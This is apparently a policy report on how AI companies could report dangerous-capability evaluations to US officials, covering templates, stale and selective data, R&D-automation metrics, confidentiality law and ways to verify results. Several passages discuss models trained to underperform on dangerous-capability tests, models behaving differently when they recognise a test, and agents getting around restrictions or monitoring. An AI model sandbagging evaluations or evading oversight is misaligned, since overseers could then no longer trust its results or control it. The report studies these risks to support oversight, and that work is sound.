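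| Model version | Final version, saved on 18 May; the company plans to release this version | Standard |
| Test | Practice Networks 1.2; all 40 tasks; unpublished | Standard |
| Grading | Success means copying a hidden file; software checks this, and staff read the record of every success | Standard rule for success; free text for checks |
| Elicitation effort | 90 staff hours, with prompts refined on 12 other networks | Standard for hours; free text for methods |
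| Human baseline | Six security professionals got into 38 of 60 networks (ten each), with hacking tools, one attempt and eight hours per network | Standard for numbers; free text for who they were |
| Last comparable result | March checkpoint: 13 of 40 under common conditions | Standard |
| Company's threshold | 15 of 40 under common conditions, set in January; crossed | Free text |
| Doubts and surprises | Two successes used flaws that the test's designers hadn't planned; one tester thinks the networks are easier than real ones | Free text |

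The results go in a second table on the same page. All its fields are standard.

| | Common conditions | Best effort | As sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Off | Off | On |
| Tools | None | Hacking tools | None |
| Attempts per network | 1 | 10, any success counts | 1 |
| Limit per attempt | 2 hours, $20 of computing | 8 hours, $100 of computing | 2 hours, $20 of computing |
| Networks entered, of 40 | 22 (55%) | 34 (85%) | 3 (8%) |
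| 95% range for similar networks | 40% to 69% | 71% to 93% | 3% to 20% |

Each company would report its results in three columns. Officials would use the first to compare companies, so every company would have to use the same settings. For the second, each company would choose the settings that draw the most capability out of its model, and list them. The third would show what an ordinary customer gets from the model when not trying to bypass its safeguards. If a company could report only one column, it would have to choose between a fair comparison and a realistic estimate of danger.

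This arrangement follows a distinction in the guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Evaluators should always score answers the same way, but whether they should also use identical prompts and settings depends on what they want to know. A prompt that suits one model may work badly on another, so identical prompts can make a capable model look weak.

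The ranges come from a formula called the Wilson interval, because the simpler calculation used for the 30-task test is unreliable near 0% and 100%. For 3 successes out of 40, that calculation would give a lower limit below zero. The template should name the formula, or two companies could report different ranges for the same result.

The company's threshold has to stay in free text for now, because companies word their thresholds so differently. Stelling and colleagues also scored all twelve companies below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

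The main finding comes first because many readers won't get much further. All the policy specialists Reuel and colleagues interviewed said that policymakers need clear takeaways because they have little time to piece together technical details. A careful official should still check the main finding against the results table. For example, "Gets into 8% of networks" would be true of Heron 3 as sold, but very misleading as a summary.

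The prompts, software settings and full records of each run won't fit on one page, so the company should keep them and send them when officials ask. Anyone who wants to repeat the test independently will need them, particularly because outside testers have mostly worked on checkpoints through a remote connection (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). A company that also writes a model report for European regulators could reuse many of the same entries.

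### Whether a fixed format would freeze bad tests

Tests of AI models go out of date quickly. Axios quotes Stanford's 2026 AI Index as warning that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months", meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for anyone to tell them apart. The identical virology scores of o3 and o1 may be an example. If a government form required the same test every quarter for three years, officials could see no change in the scores while the models became much more dangerous.

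Companies might also train their models for a test when they know officials will read the results. This usually means pushing the score up, but on a test of dangerous abilities a company may prefer a low score, and could train its model to fail or refuse tasks that resemble the known ones. The model would look safer in the results but be just as dangerous on slightly different tasks. Some of this can happen by accident, when test questions end up in the training data.

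Companies can standardise the conditions and let the tests change. In the template, a company can replace "Practice Networks 1.2" with a harder test and keep the same fields for attempts, safeguards and uncertainty. NIST (2026) takes a similar approach in its draft TEVV-Athlon framework, which gives evaluators a common structure to adapt to different AI systems.

This reply answers the worry about freezing bad tests well, but it creates a problem for anyone following a trend. A score of 36 on an old test and 12 on a new one doesn't mean that the model got worse. Companies can deal with this by running both tests on the same model for at least one round. If Heron 3 gets 36 of 40 on the old test and 12 of 40 on the new one, and its successor gets 38 and 24, officials can see that the old test captured little of the improvement. The overlap requires one extra test run, which seems worthwhile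 to keep the record unbroken.

Standard conditions can go out of date. A two-hour limit that is generous for one generation of models might be far too short for the next, if the newer models can work usefully for days. The agreed conditions therefore need a version number and a regular review, perhaps every six months. Until the next review, the best-effort column would show what the model can do with more time.

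Training for the test is harder to prevent. Keeping the tasks secret helps, and outside testers can do this, but a company that runs its own test has to be able to see it. In July 2026, NIST announced AITE, a voluntary programme that tests models on hidden data in a closed environment. Its first three tasks involve analysing images, so it doesn't yet cover hacking or weapons. Until officials have hidden tests for those subjects, they could ask companies to write some new tasks for each report and give the scores on old and new tasks separately. A model that does far better or far worse on the old tasks than on the new ones has probably learned something about the test.

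Someone also has to choose the shared test. Axios reports that the testing lab Irregular released a new cyber benchmark in late June and that Wiz and Vals AI have been developing their own, but that each benchmark measures something different. If every company picks its own test, the scores won't be comparable even if the forms are identical. CAISI could name one test per subject for the common-conditions column and replace it when the best models get close to full marks. Companies could still add results from any test they think is better.

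## How late and uneven reports distort the picture of AI progress

Officials can have a clear report from every company and still misjudge how fast AI is improving. Old data describe models that newer ones have overtaken. Selective data show only what a company chose to measure or send, and data from different companies often can't be combined because the companies measure different things. These problems need separate remedies. A shorter deadline, for example, would not make results comparable between two companies that count research tasks differently.

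### Old data

Suppose a company tests its best model on the last day of each quarter and takes 45 days to prepare the report. The newest data are 45 days old when the report arrives. The next report comes about 91 days later, so just before then officials are relying on data about 136 days old.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If the computing cost of a hacking task fell steadily at that rate, a task reported at $100 would cost about $73 after 45 days, when the report arrives, and about $38 after 136 days, just before the next one.

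This example is only an illustration, because the cost of hacking may fall faster or slower than the cost of answering benchmark questions, and no public federal arrangement sets a 45-day schedule. Readers can still use the same arithmetic to compare possible schedules.

| Reports | Preparation time | Age of newest data | Fall in cost when the data are oldest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | 45 days | 45 to 136 days | 2.6 times |
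| Quarterly | 10 days | 10 to 101 days | 2.0 times |
| Monthly | 45 days | 45 to 75 days | 1.7 times |
| Monthly | 10 days | 10 to 40 days | 1.3 times |

Cutting the preparation time is probably the cheapest improvement, since it requires no extra tests.

Officials who know the trend can correct for old data by assuming that models have kept improving at the usual rate. This correction fails when the rate changes, which is when they most need to know. If the rate doubles the day after a quarterly test, officials get the first result that reflects the change about 136 days later. One high score could be luck, so they would probably want a second, which arrives about 227 days after the change.

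OpenAI's figures on its staff's AI use show how quickly a number can go out of date. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published on 6 September, reported that in mid-August the company's median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. By October the figure was $2,400. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, an analysis of the company's data for Epoch AI, found the growth rate given in its title. At that rate, a figure 45 days old is too low by a factor of about 2.8, and one 136 days old by a factor of about 22. Spending on agents can, however, grow much faster than what the agents achieve.

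### Selective data

In a hypothetical example, two laboratories' models both improve steadily from 20% to 50% on the same test over a year. Laboratory A reports every quarter, while Laboratory B reports only at the start and end of the year. For simplicity, the example assumes that reports arrive instantly.

| Time | True score of both | Latest report from A | Latest report from B | Apparent gap |
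|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0 points |
| 3 months | 27.5% | 27.5% | 20% | 7.5 points |
| 6 months | 35% | 35% | 20% | 15 points |
| 9 months | 42.5% | 42.5% | 20% | 22.5 points |
| 12 months | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

At mid-year, officials see a 15-point gap that does not exist. At the end of the year, Company B seems to jump 30 points overnight, and someone may waste weeks looking for a breakthrough to explain it. Company A looks more dangerous than B for most of the year only because it reports more often. It may therefore attract more restrictions, which gives companies a reason to report less often. Officials can avoid part of this error by ending each company's line on a chart at its last report, instead of assuming that nothing has changed since.

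The timing of public releases similarly distorted the picture of Google's progress in 2026. In July, Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) reported staff complaints about feeling one step behind competitors. In August, the research firm SemiAnalysis said Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab, according to DeepTech深科技's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026). Then, on 30 September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Google's new model 53 points on an index of general ability, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

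Argon was Google's first large proprietary model in more than seven months. It scored 23 points above the last one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only 12 above the smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash, so people who followed the small models were less misled. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, had also judged in August that Google was far behind. Argon went on general release on 13 October, five months before the 10th percentile of FutureSearch's forecast. FutureSearch still doesn't expect a Gemini model to top the index until about November 2027, so the sceptics weren't entirely wrong. Nobody outside Google knows how good Argon already was in August, but officials could have learned this from a private report that month.

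A company can also distort the picture by choosing which measure to report. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's median researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens (the small chunks of text a model writes) in June 2026 as in November 2025. The total time agents ran per researcher rose elevenfold by October. Over roughly the same year, the agents' success rate on research tasks of a few hours doubled. Even if all three figures are accurate, an official who sees only the first will get a very different impression from one who sees only the last.

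Choosing which test results to report can also make a model seem to improve when it hasn't. Suppose a model has a true score of 20% on each of ten 30-task tests, and the company runs them all in January and again in June. Luck alone will typically change each score by about 10 points. If the company reports only the test with the biggest rise, the reported gain will be about 16 points on average. A company that wants its model to look safe could instead report only the hacking test with the biggest fall. Companies can prevent most of this distortion by naming the tests they will report before running them.

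Reports on a single model can hide what the rest of the company is doing. In August, OpenAI restricted research on its Astra model after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. The following week, in the runs that OpenAI analysed, the computing power used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) fell by 59.2% for Astra-class models. But OpenAI moved chips to other models, which offset about 85% of this fall, and the total hardly changed. Readers of a report on Astra alone would have seen what looked like a big slowdown.

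### Figures on automated AI research that don't combine

Incompatible data are a particular problem for tracking the automation of AI research, which affects how soon AI gains other abilities. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all published figures on this automation, but the figures measure different things.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on 18 November, estimated how often agents finish the tasks that researchers give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 23% without help in March and 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026).

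Some of this rise may have come from researchers learning which tasks to give the agents, since the mix of tasks changed between March and October. The effect could be large because success varies greatly by type of work. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. If those rates stayed the same while checks grew from a tenth of the tasks in March to half in October, overall success would rise from about 30% to 52% with no improvement in the agents.

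Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety and security report from October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although some parts of the work are becoming automated while humans stay involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) gives some of the evidence. DeepMind's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

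A single laboratory could produce both OpenAI's 46% and DeepMind's 88%, so the two figures are not evidence that OpenAI is much further along. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 pieces of work to do in a month. Researchers hand 260 of them to agents, which finish 120 without help, so the success rate is 46%. People are involved in the other 880, or 88% of all the work. OpenAI's figure covers only the tasks that people chose to delegate, while DeepMind's covers all the work. Nobody can convert one figure into the other without knowing how much work OpenAI's researchers delegate or how often DeepMind's agents succeed when left alone.

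The conclusions are also compatible. Agents might finish twice as many tasks while overall progress stays steady, because researchers are waiting for computing power or good ideas. OpenAI itself warned in September that the tasks hardest to automate become the bottlenecks and that overall progress probably won't keep up with its activity figures.

Incentives may have influenced each company's choice of measures. OpenAI had publicly set a goal of building an "automated research intern" by September, and measures of delegated work helped it show that it had succeeded. DeepMind has danger thresholds for the automation and acceleration of AI research, and crossing one would create pressure for stronger precautions. FutureSearch reports that Argon's model card lists both thresholds as "not reached". These incentives don't make either company's account wrong, but they are a good reason not to let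 each company choose its own measures.

DeepMind's position has since become harder to interpret. In an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). An official with only these two statements can't tell whether the lab changed in a few weeks or Kavukcuoglu meant that AI helps a lot, which is compatible with a steady overall pace if progress would otherwise have slowed.

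Anthropic uses a different measure, the share of its AI research that its Claude models lead. According to The Rundown AI, the company estimates that this share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% by August. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, so the figures aren't comparable with OpenAI's, which cover tasks completed without help. They also rely partly on Claude's own ratings. METR, the independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate on clearly defined tasks (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the speed-up, but it had no control group, and outsiders can't check much of its best evidence because Anthropic blacked it out.

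| Company | Measure | Result | What officials still can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delegated tasks of two to four hours that agents finish without help | 23% in March, 46% in October | How much of all research people delegate |
| Google DeepMind | Code changes that a person steered or contributed to | About 88% | How much time agents saved that person |
| Google DeepMind | Internal capability index | Steady rise | How it compares with other companies' indexes |
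| Anthropic | Work that Claude led under supervision | Under 1% in February, 26% in August | Whether the work went faster |
| Anthropic, measured by METR | Pace of improvement on clearly defined tasks | 1.9 times the historical rate | Whether vaguer research sped up too |

### A common measure

METR's figure is the closest to what officials need because it describes how fast the models are improving instead of how much work the agents do. It is also the same kind of quantity as OpenAI's danger threshold, which is a generation's progress in a fifth of the time.

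Every company could use the same capability index to calculate how fast its best internal model's score rose over the past six months, then divide that rate by its own rate in a fixed earlier period, such as 2024. A company whose score rose by one point a month in 2024 and two points a month over the past six months would report a ratio of 2. The companies already do something like this separately. DeepMind tracks its internal index, and OpenAI listed an "OpenAI ECI" among its measures of research output in November.

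The ratio can't show why progress sped up, because a company might have bought twice as many chips. Companies should therefore also report how much their computing power and research staff have grown, in rounded figures if the exact ones are too sensitive. Even then, separating the effect of AI assistance from that of more chips would involve a lot of judgement.

Success rates would still be useful if companies fixed the mix of tasks. Statistical agencies face the same problem when they measure inflation, and one way they solve it is by pricing the same basket of goods each month. A company could report success rates for, say, six types of research work and combine them using each type's share of tasks in March. Then a change in what researchers delegate would no longer look like progress.

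In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue that capability benchmarks may not reflect how much automation is happening, and propose tracking other measures, such as capital's share of spending on AI research. If a laboratory spends a growing share on computing and a shrinking share on people, machines may be replacing some of their work, although expensive chips could have the same effect. They also propose tracking how researchers divide their time and how often AI systems subvert the work they are given. Subversion matters because the paper also covers whether human oversight can keep up with faster research, which a measure of speed alone would not show.

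OpenAI has called for shared standards of measurement, so a common measure would have some support in the industry, but it might not end the argument about where automation is leading. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University. It found the existing evidence too thin to track the automation of AI research and said better indicators would be valuable, but warned that new data might not settle the main disagreements. For example, a ratio of 2 could look like an early warning to someone who expects each improvement to speed up the next, but like a one-off gain to someone who expects new bottlenecks.

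### What outsiders can work out for themselves

Public benchmarks can reveal large changes in the pace of AI progress without private reports. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the previous two, and that the change came in April 2024. Growth in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, a separate measure, sped up by 40% in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of models trained to reason at length before answering.

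Finding a change like this takes a long time because an analyst needs many results from before and after it. Nobody could have been confident about this one in the summer of 2024. The two measures also give dates six months apart and different sizes for the change. Evidence this late and imprecise is good enough for an official deciding whether to speed up a five-year research programme, but much less useful for one who has to decide this month whether banks need urgent repairs.

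Independent testers can look more closely at a particular model, but they often depend on its developer for information. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it used its own tests, records of the model's reasoning, and OpenAI's statements about matters such as training and expected capabilities. It made a deliberately aggressive six-month extrapolation and concluded that further development would pose low risk if trends held. METR couldn't rule out that a new algorithm or a much larger training run would sharply break the trend, and a company's own researchers would probably anticipate either one long before METR did.

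Government evaluations could solve much of the problem of incompatible results. CAISSI can run one test in the same way on several companies' models, so its scores don't depend on the companies' choices. Britain's AI Security Institute has published a record of trends from such work, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on its tests of models released between 2022 and October 2025. CAISSI may keep a similar record for officials, but it no longer publishes its research.

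CAISI's picture still depends on which models it receives and when. If one company provides models in early training and another provides only finished models, the results will have the same false gaps as the two laboratories' reports. Testing a model also can't show how much of a company's research that model is doing.

The biggest gap in public knowledge is about unreleased models, though outsiders sometimes get evidence about them. On 6 October, OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model, many with formal proofs that others could check. But OpenAI chose the subject and the date, and mathematical ability is little evidence of whether the same model can break into a hospital's network.

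Only the company has some of the most useful clues. Charnock and colleagues suggest asking what share of the computing power used to run models internally goes to models doing sensitive work such as AI research. Giving a model more computing power while it works can make it far more capable without new training, so a sharp rise in that share could be an early sign of stronger internal systems. They also note that Anthropic reported a fourfold average rise in staff productivity from Mythos Preview. Outsiders can't check that figure, and it is compatible with METR's lower estimate for the pace of progress, since faster staff may still have to wait for experiments to finish.

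### Whether public evidence is enough

A sceptic could argue that more reports would add little. The leading companies release models so often that public scores are rarely far out of date, and Google alone had launched four Gemini 4 models by late November. Independent testers score new models quickly. Companies also voluntarily publish a lot about their internal work, and most government decisions don't depend on whether a score is two months old. If experts would disagree even with better data, private reports might only give each side more numbers to quote.

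Officials can learn a great deal from Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis about roughly how fast AI is improving, and they shouldn't ask companies to repeat what anyone can look up. Public evidence is least useful when officials have to prepare for a model before the public sees it. In August 2026, public evidence suggested to several careful observers that Google had dropped out of the leading group of AI companies, and they were badly wrong about how soon it would return.

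The value of private reports depends mainly on how far companies' best internal models are ahead of their public ones. If the lead is six weeks, the 13-fold annual fall in cost implies that reaching a given score costs about 1.3 times as much with public models as with internal ones. If the lead is six months, it costs about 3.6 times as much. Outsiders can't tell from public evidence which lead is closer to the truth.

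A company could show how far its best internal model is ahead of its best public model by reporting one line each quarter with both models' scores on the same test, with dates. If the lead stayed at a few weeks for a year or two, the sceptics would have a strong case, and officials could reasonably ask companies to report less.

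## How the government protects, checks and passes on results

If a company regularly told officials how far its best internal model was ahead of its best public one, rivals and foreign spies would want that information too. A company deciding how much to report therefore needs to know who can read its results, and officials need a way to check that the results are true.

### What could leak

A detailed report on an unusually capable model would be worth stealing, even though it shouldn't include the weights needed to run the model. Criminals could use a list of unrepaired software flaws to attack hospitals before the repairs arrive, and anyone with an account could use a technique that gets past the model's safeguards. Rivals would like to see the company's training schedule. So would stock traders, since two leading AI companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, according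 to the *Complaint* (2026) in the nonprofit Protect Democracy's lawsuit for records of the government's AI reviews.

Congressional Research Service analysts warned in July that gathering sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could attract malicious actors. Reports from five companies, stored together, would show which models are best at which attacks and whose safeguards are weakest, which none of the companies knows in full. The testing centre is part of the Commerce Department, and in 2023 hackers linked to China read the emails of Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary. Classified networks are safer, but if Senator Warner's account of the Mythos exercise is right, a model got into almost all of them within hours.

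The simplest protection is for companies to send less information. A company could report that its model found 60 flaws in hospital software, but give the details only to the software's makers and the federal clearinghouse. It could keep the full test records on its own computers and let officials read them there.

The drawback is that the company might alter the records later. To show that it hasn't, the company could send officials a cryptographic hash of each file along with the report. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file's contents, and changing even one score in the file would almost certainly produce a different string. The hash can't show that the company recorded the results honestly in the first place.

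### What the law keeps confidential

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that an agency gets from a company. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The Court didn't decide whether the promise is always necessary, so a company should get one in writing before sending anything. Unpublished test scores should then qualify fairly easily, but scores the company has published in a system card won't.

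Before 2019, information that companies volunteered often had stronger protection than information they had to submit. Under *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC*, a 1992 decision of the federal appeals court in Washington, an agency could withhold volunteered information if the company wouldn't normally make it public. The court worried that companies would stop volunteering information if agencies released it. To withhold required information, an agency generally had to show that release would probably do harm, for example to the company's competitive position. The Supreme Court dropped the competitive-harm test in 2019, so Exemption 4 now protects required reports about as well as voluntary ones.

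Some other laws still treat voluntary and required reports differently.

| Law | What it protects | Voluntary or required | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOIA Exemption 4 | Unpublished commercial information | Both | Doesn't cover what the company has published |
| Trade Secrets Act | Trade secrets that officials learn at work; an official who leaks one can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year | Both | Doesn't apply if another law authorises the disclosure |
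| Critical Infrastructure Information Act, 2002 | Information about the security of essential systems, such as power grids | Voluntary only | A general capability score may not count |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, 2015 | Software flaws, other signs of cyberattack, and defensive measures | Voluntary | Temporary; probably doesn't cover biology or AI research results |
| Defense Production Act | Answers to compulsory surveys, if the company asks for confidentiality | Required | The president can allow disclosure if secrecy would harm national defence |

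The 2015 Act is the least dependable. Congress let its protections lapse for about six weeks in autumn 2025, according to Protect Democracy, and then extended them for only months at a time. The Act still protects information that companies shared before a lapse, but a company should check that it is in force before sharing anything new.

Classification limits who in the government can read a document. Officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so a company's own copy of its scores doesn't become classified when it sends them to the government. However, officials can classify their own assessment of the model, and then most of the company's engineers and most of the people who repair hospital software can't read it. It would often make sense to put the sensitive part of an assessment in a separate document, so that people without security clearances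 can read the rest.

Except for some limits in the 2002 and 2015 laws, these protections cover only disclosure. They wouldn't stop the Commerce Department from restricting a model after reading an alarming result.

The voluntary framework that the White House finished in August is supposed to set rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure for the period when the government has access to a model, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The framework is unpublished, so a company that hasn't seen it can't tell how well the government would protect its model.

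### Four ways to check a report

Officials can't tell from a page of results whether a company tested its model on 40 practice networks or tested it on 60 and left out the 20 with the worst results. At least four groups could check, and each would see different evidence.

**Government testers** can repeat the company's tests on the version of the model they receive. This should expose a badly wrong score, but smaller errors are hard to distinguish from chance. If a company reports that its model broke into 22 of 40 networks, the model would have to break into about 31 of 40 similar networks in the government's test before chance became an unlikely explanation for the difference. Repeating the tests also can't reveal which tests the company left out. A model that recognises a test may behave differently than in ordinary use, which could make both the company's and the government's results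 misleading.

**Embedded assessors** work inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock et al., September 2026) proposes giving independent evaluators much the same access as employees to internal systems, staff and documents, usually in the company's offices. It focuses on the risks of companies using their own AI models internally. Assessors would examine whether monitoring catches harmful behaviour by AI agents, whether staff act on the alerts, whether agents can get around their restrictions, and whether models behave as intended throughout development. Assessors with this access could also compare a company's report to the government with its test logs, and ask an engineer about a missing run.

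There have been two small trials so far. In the first, the METR researcher tested Anthropic's monitoring for three weeks in March. In the second, after the Hugging Face break-in, METR and Redwood Research, another independent group, spent six days at OpenAI. They couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Assessors who work on site can still have poor access, so Charnock and colleagues recommend that they get whatever they ask for unless the company gives a specific reason to refuse.

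The paper also recommends continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. The company could remove sensitive details but not embarrassing ones, and the assessors would note whether the cuts affected their conclusions. Serious problems would go to a senior employee, then to the board, and to a government body only if neither dealt with them. Officials relying on the company's results would therefore learn of these problems quite late. The assessors could instead confirm to CAISI every quarter that the company's report matches its records.

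Companies worry that assessors will see trade secrets or find something embarrassing, and the work takes up staff time. The paper suggests supervising the assessors, limiting what they can take away, and making them wait before joining a rival company. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what the assessors would cost. Five full-time assessors at each of five companies would cost $7.5 million a year if each assessor cost $300,000.

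Anthropic's Dario Amodei has committed to an ongoing arrangement, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has promised evaluators similar access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support. These promises are voluntary, so a company could presumably withdraw after a bad report.

**External auditors** are part of the September accord, although little about their work is public. An auditor normally checks whether a company followed its own procedures, such as whether it ran the tests its safety policy requires and whether the board saw the results. This is probably the cheapest of the four methods, but it may well miss a weak test that the company ran as planned.

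The choice of auditor also matters, because an auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that safety claims rest entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies chose. The proposed clearinghouse would accredit and fund assessors independently. The Trump administration hasn't said how it will monitor what companies do under the accord, according to ABC News.

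**Federally funded research centres** could check the government's own work. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, do long-term research for a sponsoring agency. Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, proposed in October that the Defense Department appoint some of them as outside assessors of the classified cyber testing process. They could catch technical errors in the NSA's benchmark or in how the agency applies it to a particular model. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

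The centres have secure buildings and experienced staff, and they don't depend on AI companies for money. They would be less independent of the government, because they depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. Liu accepts that another assessor adds time and expense, but thinks the cost is manageable because the centres already work under contract. The added time could be a bigger problem than the expense if it comes out of a 30-day review.

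| Method | What it can verify | What it would probably miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat tests by government | Scores of the version officials receive | Omitted tests, earlier checkpoints, effects on research speed | Government testers and computing; a possible delay to release |
| Embedded assessors | Test logs, internal use, monitoring, staff accounts | Whatever the company keeps from them | Full-time experts, company staff time, exposure of secrets |
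| Auditors under the accord | Whether the company followed its procedures | Weak tests that followed the procedures | Probably a fee from the company |
| Federally funded centres | Quality of the government's benchmark and decisions | Most of what happens inside the company | Contract money and review time |

The easiest way for a company to mislead officials is to leave out a test, since every number in its report can still be accurate. Embedded assessors are the most likely to notice the omission, so they would add the most to what officials can already do. Repeating a test is still worth the expense when an important decision depends on one score.

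### False statements and whistleblowers

Lying to a federal agency is a crime even when the report is voluntary. Under section 1001 of the federal criminal code, a person who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement can go to prison for up to five years. For example, an executive who knowingly reported 14 successes when the company's testers had recorded 34 could not defend the report by saying it was voluntary.

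Omissions are much harder to prosecute. The same law covers concealing a material fact, but in *United States v. Safavian* (2008) the federal appeals court in Washington overturned concealment convictions because the defendant had no legal duty to disclose the facts. A company that volunteers its cyber scores but leaves out an alarming biology result has therefore probably committed no crime, unless the omission makes something in the report false. Prosecutors would also struggle to bring a case over a test that understated a model's abilities, because poor elicitation can easily be an honest mistake.

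Officials can partly fix incomplete reporting by asking direct questions. If a report has to state whether the company ran any other tests on the same subject, a company that knowingly answers "no" when it did has made a false statement. A named executive could also sign a short declaration that the list of tests is complete. The company could still refuse to provide one, but officials would notice the refusal.

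When a company leaves a result out of its reports, someone inside the company usually knows. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing safety staff who tell federal authorities or the state attorney general about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of SB 53. The protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who came across the result might not be protected.

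Federal trade-secret law also protects a person who gives an official a company secret in confidence, but only if the purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Leaving a result out of a voluntary report may not violate any law, so that provision might not protect an employee who disclosed the omission. Such a tip is better as a reason to question the company than as proof, because one employee may have seen only part of the testing.

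### CAISSI's money and independence

CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to ABC News. This is very little for checking the work of several of the world's richest companies. If 20 CAISSI testers each used as much AI as OpenAI's median researcher did in October ($2,400 a day), their AI use over 250 working days would cost $12 million, excluding salaries.

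The comparison is a little unfair, since developers may give CAISI free access to their models, and evaluators from other agencies sometimes join its tests. CAISI had also carried out more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. The budget might cover a few careful reviews each year, but not continuous work at every company. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

The centre has also had no permanent leader for months. Collin Burns left as director in April, days after the centre hired him. His successor, Chris Falls, stayed for a few months. ABC News reports that Falls resigned, while a letter from Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, cites public reports that the White House ousted both men. The head of NIST is now also the centre's acting director. An acting director with another full-time job may find it harder to defend an unwelcome finding, or to assure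 companies that next year's leaders will handle their results the same way.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften or bury findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen. The informality is itself a problem, because nobody outside can tell who is allowed to change a conclusion. CAISSI could partly address this by filing a dated copy of its testers' findings before anyone at the White House comments, so that an inspector general or a congressional committee could later compare it with the final version.

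### Who else learns the results

The government used to publish its test results more often. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that officials told CAISI in June 2026 to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the president's new order.

Members of both parties objected. Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to the White House's cyber and science offices on 26 June. Senator Budd's office (2026) published the letter and argued that CAISI's research helps American companies build better models and benchmarks. In August, Congressman Khanna (2026) asked the Commerce Department to justify the halt and explain why CAISI had removed documents about its testing agreements. He also complained that CAISI wouldn't publish findings on content manipulation by Chinese AI. CAISI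 still wasn't publishing in November, three months after the White House announced that the framework was finished.

The White House never planned to release the August AI framework itself, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Staff went through it with invited companies on 4 August, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

Some of the framework's contents leaked. People briefed on the meetings told Axios (*Scoop*, 4 August 2026) that the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It leaves out open models and doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". Axios later reported (*Scoop*, 9 September 2026) that the framework has no process for companies to publicly report incidents that models cause before release. It also reported that even the briefed companies were largely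 relying on memory of its contents, which makes the framework hard to follow precisely.

Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported that firms that weren't briefed may decide not to take part because they know too little about the framework. That would be a serious problem for a voluntary scheme. Allied governments also lack information. It was still unclear in October whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

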